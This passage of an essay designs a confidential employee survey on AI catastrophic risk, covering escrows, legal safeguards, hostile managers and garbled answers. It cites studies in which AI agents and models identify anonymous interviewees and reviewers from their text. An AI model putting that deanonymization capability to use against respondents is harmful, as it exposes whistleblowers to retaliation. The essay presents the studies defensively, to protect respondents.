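Rounding helps only if it is coarse. If the auditor had rounded the team's two averages to the nearest whole percent, a manager could still have calculated that the leaver's answer was between 37.5% and 52.5%. Rounding to the nearest five points widens the range to between 7.5% and 82.5%, so he learns very little. But it also hides a rise in the average from 3% to 7%, because both round to 5%.

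Fixed publication dates make it harder to connect a change in the figures to one person. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, recommend them for universities that publish counts of harassment complaints. If Yale Law School's total rose by one shortly after a professor harassed a student, the professor could guess who had complained. With fixed dates, several people will usually have joined, left or changed their minds between reports, but readers get older information. In this design the dates depend on the release, so the board still gets the results before it has to decide.

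### What a written comment reveals

Comments are harder to protect than numbers, and language models have made them much harder to protect. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. By their own judgment, the agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Running an agent like this cost them $1 to $4 per profile.

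Deleting names is not enough to keep survey responses confidential, because AI models can sometimes identify people from the remaining text. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people. They masked the names in a sample of the interviews that AI models could already identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of cases. Real interviews were considerably safer. Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches in Anthropic's full collection of 1,250, though they had no answer key to show how many they had missed.

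Those agents could search for facts, such as a description of a project that matches a published paper. A model can also recognize an author without looking anything up. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no list of candidates, but it named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It did best with people whose writing was probably common in its training data.

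This is bad news for AI safety researchers, many of whom publish papers and review other people's. Their manager would also have an easier task than the model did, with only 60 candidates and years of their internal messages to compare. None of these studies tested that situation, though, and a three-sentence comment contains fewer clues than a full review. Even a poor guess can do harm. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it was at least 25% confident, so a manager who trusted guesses like these would blame the wrong person about one time in eight.

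Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite the comment is only a partial defense. The content stays the same, and "The monitor missed the March attack because nobody had logged the tool calls" points to the same few people in any style. The auditor should therefore never pass on a comment, even a paraphrased one. It should write its own summary of the reasons, combine similar ones and leave out details that fewer than ten people knew. The board loses some useful detail, but it can send questions back through the auditor.

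Before sending the summary, the auditor can ask a model to guess who gave each reason. Wen and Li describe a 2025 method that similarly uses a simulated attacker to guide repeated rewriting, although earlier tests of such defenses had not included attackers with web search. The auditor should not run this check on the developer's own service, where the developer might be able to read the comments.

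### Waiting for a second person

Between surveys, an employee who notices something worrying has to decide whether to be the first to speak. An information escrow lets her deposit a statement with an independent agent, who passes it on only if enough other people deposit matching ones. Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment, where a victim may be willing to make the second complaint against a professor but not the first.

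They simulated a university, using informal guesses from professors and students about how victims would behave. An escrow that released complaints once there were two against the same professor raised the chance that a harassing professor faced an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. Almost three-quarters of the deposits never found a match, and requiring three complaints raised that share to 97%. When they assumed that 70% of victims would have complained directly without an escrow, instead of 10%, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, because some people who would have spoken up deposited complaints that were never released.

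An AI company could use an escrow for suspicions that several people might share, such as "I think someone left a failed test out of the risk report." Two independent statements about the same test are much stronger evidence than one, and an employee who isn't sure she understood what she saw has a good reason to wait for another. Escrow is a poor way to collect probabilities. If only one of the 60 employees had put the risk above 20%, her answer would have stayed in escrow, even though she might have been the only one who saw the relevant test. A match could also arrive after the release.

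Escrow could also help employees who want to object publicly but not alone. Each would tell the agent how many signatures, including her own, a letter must have before she will sign it by name. Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 4 and 20. The first four can sign together, because none of them asked for more than four signatures. If one of those who said 4 had said 5, the agent would release no names. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a cryptographic system that allows individual thresholds. Ayres and Unkovic prefer a single threshold, because individual ones are hard to explain and would probably lead to fewer investigations. But the flexibility seems worth having for an open letter, because some people could bear to lose much more than others.

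A manager might deposit a fake objection to find out who else objects. To discourage this, Ayres and Unkovic would send matched complaints straight to the authorities, without first introducing the complainants to one another. They would also stop people from withdrawing a deposit for a year or two.

There is little field evidence so far. G²LM|LIC (2025), a research program on labor markets in poorer countries, reported on an experiment with a helpline for garment workers in Bangladesh. Training workers about the helpline raised calls about non-urgent problems by 44% but did not raise calls about urgent ones. The escrow part of the experiment was still running.

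### Lawsuits, subpoenas and the list of names

If the model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers would want to know which employees had foreseen it, and a court might order the auditor to hand over the list. A congressional committee could also demand the list, as one demanded the Kabul cable. A contract promising confidentiality might not block either demand.

Investors could also sue, claiming that the company misled them, if executives told them the model was very safe after three employees had put the risk above 20%. Publishing the counts reduces this danger. However, the board knows the results two weeks before the public does, so if the company is publicly traded, anyone who has seen the report should be barred from trading its shares until day 28.

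Most of these disputes are about what the board knew and when. The auditor's report shows this without naming anyone, so the auditor should offer it first and resist handing over more. It also helps if the company never has the survey answers. Ayres and Unkovic advise keeping an escrow service legally separate from the employer, and the employer should agree from the start that it has no claim to the deposits. One of their reasons is that nearly all employees have a right to see documents that their employer uses in decisions about their jobs. If the company held the comments, a manager criticized in one might be able to demand a copy.

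The auditor's contract should list the only grounds for revealing a name. One is the employee's written consent, which she might give if she sues for retaliation. Another is a binding court order, but only after the auditor has contested it and, where the law allows, warned her. The contract might add an emergency in which people are likely to die unless the board can speak to her directly, though the auditor can nearly always relay the board's questions. A request from the chief executive or a forecast that turned out wrong is not a ground. The company should pay for the auditor's legal defense in advance, because it may be reluctant to pay once a dispute involves protecting its own dissenters. Lawyers would need to check these rules in each jurisdiction where the company has staff.

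The auditor needs the names until it has made the calls and scored the forecasts. It can store the answers under random codes and keep the key that links codes to names on a separate computer with no internet connection. It deletes the written comments on day 28 and the key after 12 months, when the periods in the first two questions have ended. An employee who wants a longer track record can ask the auditor to keep her name. Employees can also ask for a dated copy of their answers in case they later need evidence. The auditor shouldn't send copies to everyone, because a manager could then pressure people to show him theirs.

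If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, as in the earlier illustration, keeping the key for a year raises the chance that a manager identifies one of the three from 5% to about 6%. Keeping it for ten years raises it to about 14%, above the 12.5% that the hypothetical employee would accept. The contract must set the deletion dates before anyone answers. Once a lawsuit has started or is clearly coming, destroying the key could itself be illegal, and the auditor would have to suspend the deletion.

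### A hostile manager

Suppose a vice president wants to know who answered above 20%. He can't learn this from who gets a call, because everyone gets one. He may ask people directly, so the company has to treat asking as misconduct. He may also tell his team before the survey that everybody sensible puts the risk below 1%. The auditor can't prevent that, but it can ask in every call whether anyone tried to influence the answers and tell the board how many people said yes.

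He can also watch what the auditor does next. If it asks for the monitoring team's logs the day after the calls end, he will suspect that someone on that team complained. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. It proposes that the auditor choose inspections partly at random, so that someone who sees every inspection can hardly tell whether a particular report exists. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number, δ. If δ is 0.1, watching the inspections can improve his chance of guessing correctly by at most five percentage points.

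The simplest way to do this is to follow the reports some of the time and pick a team at random otherwise, but Richter and Kusner prove that this is almost useless. With four teams and a δ of 0.1, this method misses the team with the most reports at least 65% of the time, compared with 75% for a purely random choice. Their own method adds random noise to the number of reports about each team. It works much better when one team has far more reports than the others, but a survey of 60 people will rarely produce such a gap. It would be simpler for the auditor to request logs from every team on a date set before the survey opens.

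The board's actions can also reveal that it is relying on the survey. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) argues that anyone who acts on a confidential report should be able to justify the action on independent grounds. If the board wants another test of the monitor, it should be able to justify the request by pointing to a gap in the company's risk report, without mentioning the survey.

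### A careless respondent

One of the 18 people who answered 0.5% may have meant a probability of 0.5, or 50%. Nobody would notice, because 0.5% looks like an ordinary answer. The form can reduce such mistakes by displaying "1 in 200" next to the number, and the auditor can catch the rest by reading each answer back during the call. Correcting this mistake would raise the number of people above 20% from three to four, but the median would stay at 2%. The median is often recommended because a typing error hardly affects it, but that also means a real warning hardly affects it.

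Other people won't care enough to think about their answers, and protecting them won't change that. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers produced more reports of misbehavior but not the improvement in detection that theory predicted. Less informative reports were only part of the reason. An AI company should therefore judge its survey by whether the board learns something it can check, not by how many people report a risk.

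### A captured custodian

An auditor that hopes to keep the contract might drop the three highest answers or persuade those employees to lower them during the calls. The survey software can guard against dropped answers by sending a copy of every coded answer, without names, to a second organization that does its own count. The auditor has to publish the counts from before and after the calls to guard against persuasion. If five people changed their answers and all five moved down, readers would have reason to ask why. The company must also not be able to approve or block the results.

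None of this would stop an auditor from privately telling a manager who the three were. Employees who fear such a leak need protection from the custodian itself. Columbia Business School (2023) describes hard garbling, a technique researchers tested in a survey about harassment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The software randomly recorded some "no" answers as "yes," so a recorded "yes" did not prove that the worker had said "yes." Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from a base of 1.8%.

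The AI company could garble a yes-or-no version of its third question, "Should we delay the release?" Suppose three of the 60 employees answer yes and the software changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% probability. About 14 of the recorded answers will then be yes. The board can correct for the expected number of false ones, but chance could put its estimate of the real ones anywhere from zero to about ten. The board could not tell whether anybody wanted a delay, and the auditor would not know whom to ask.
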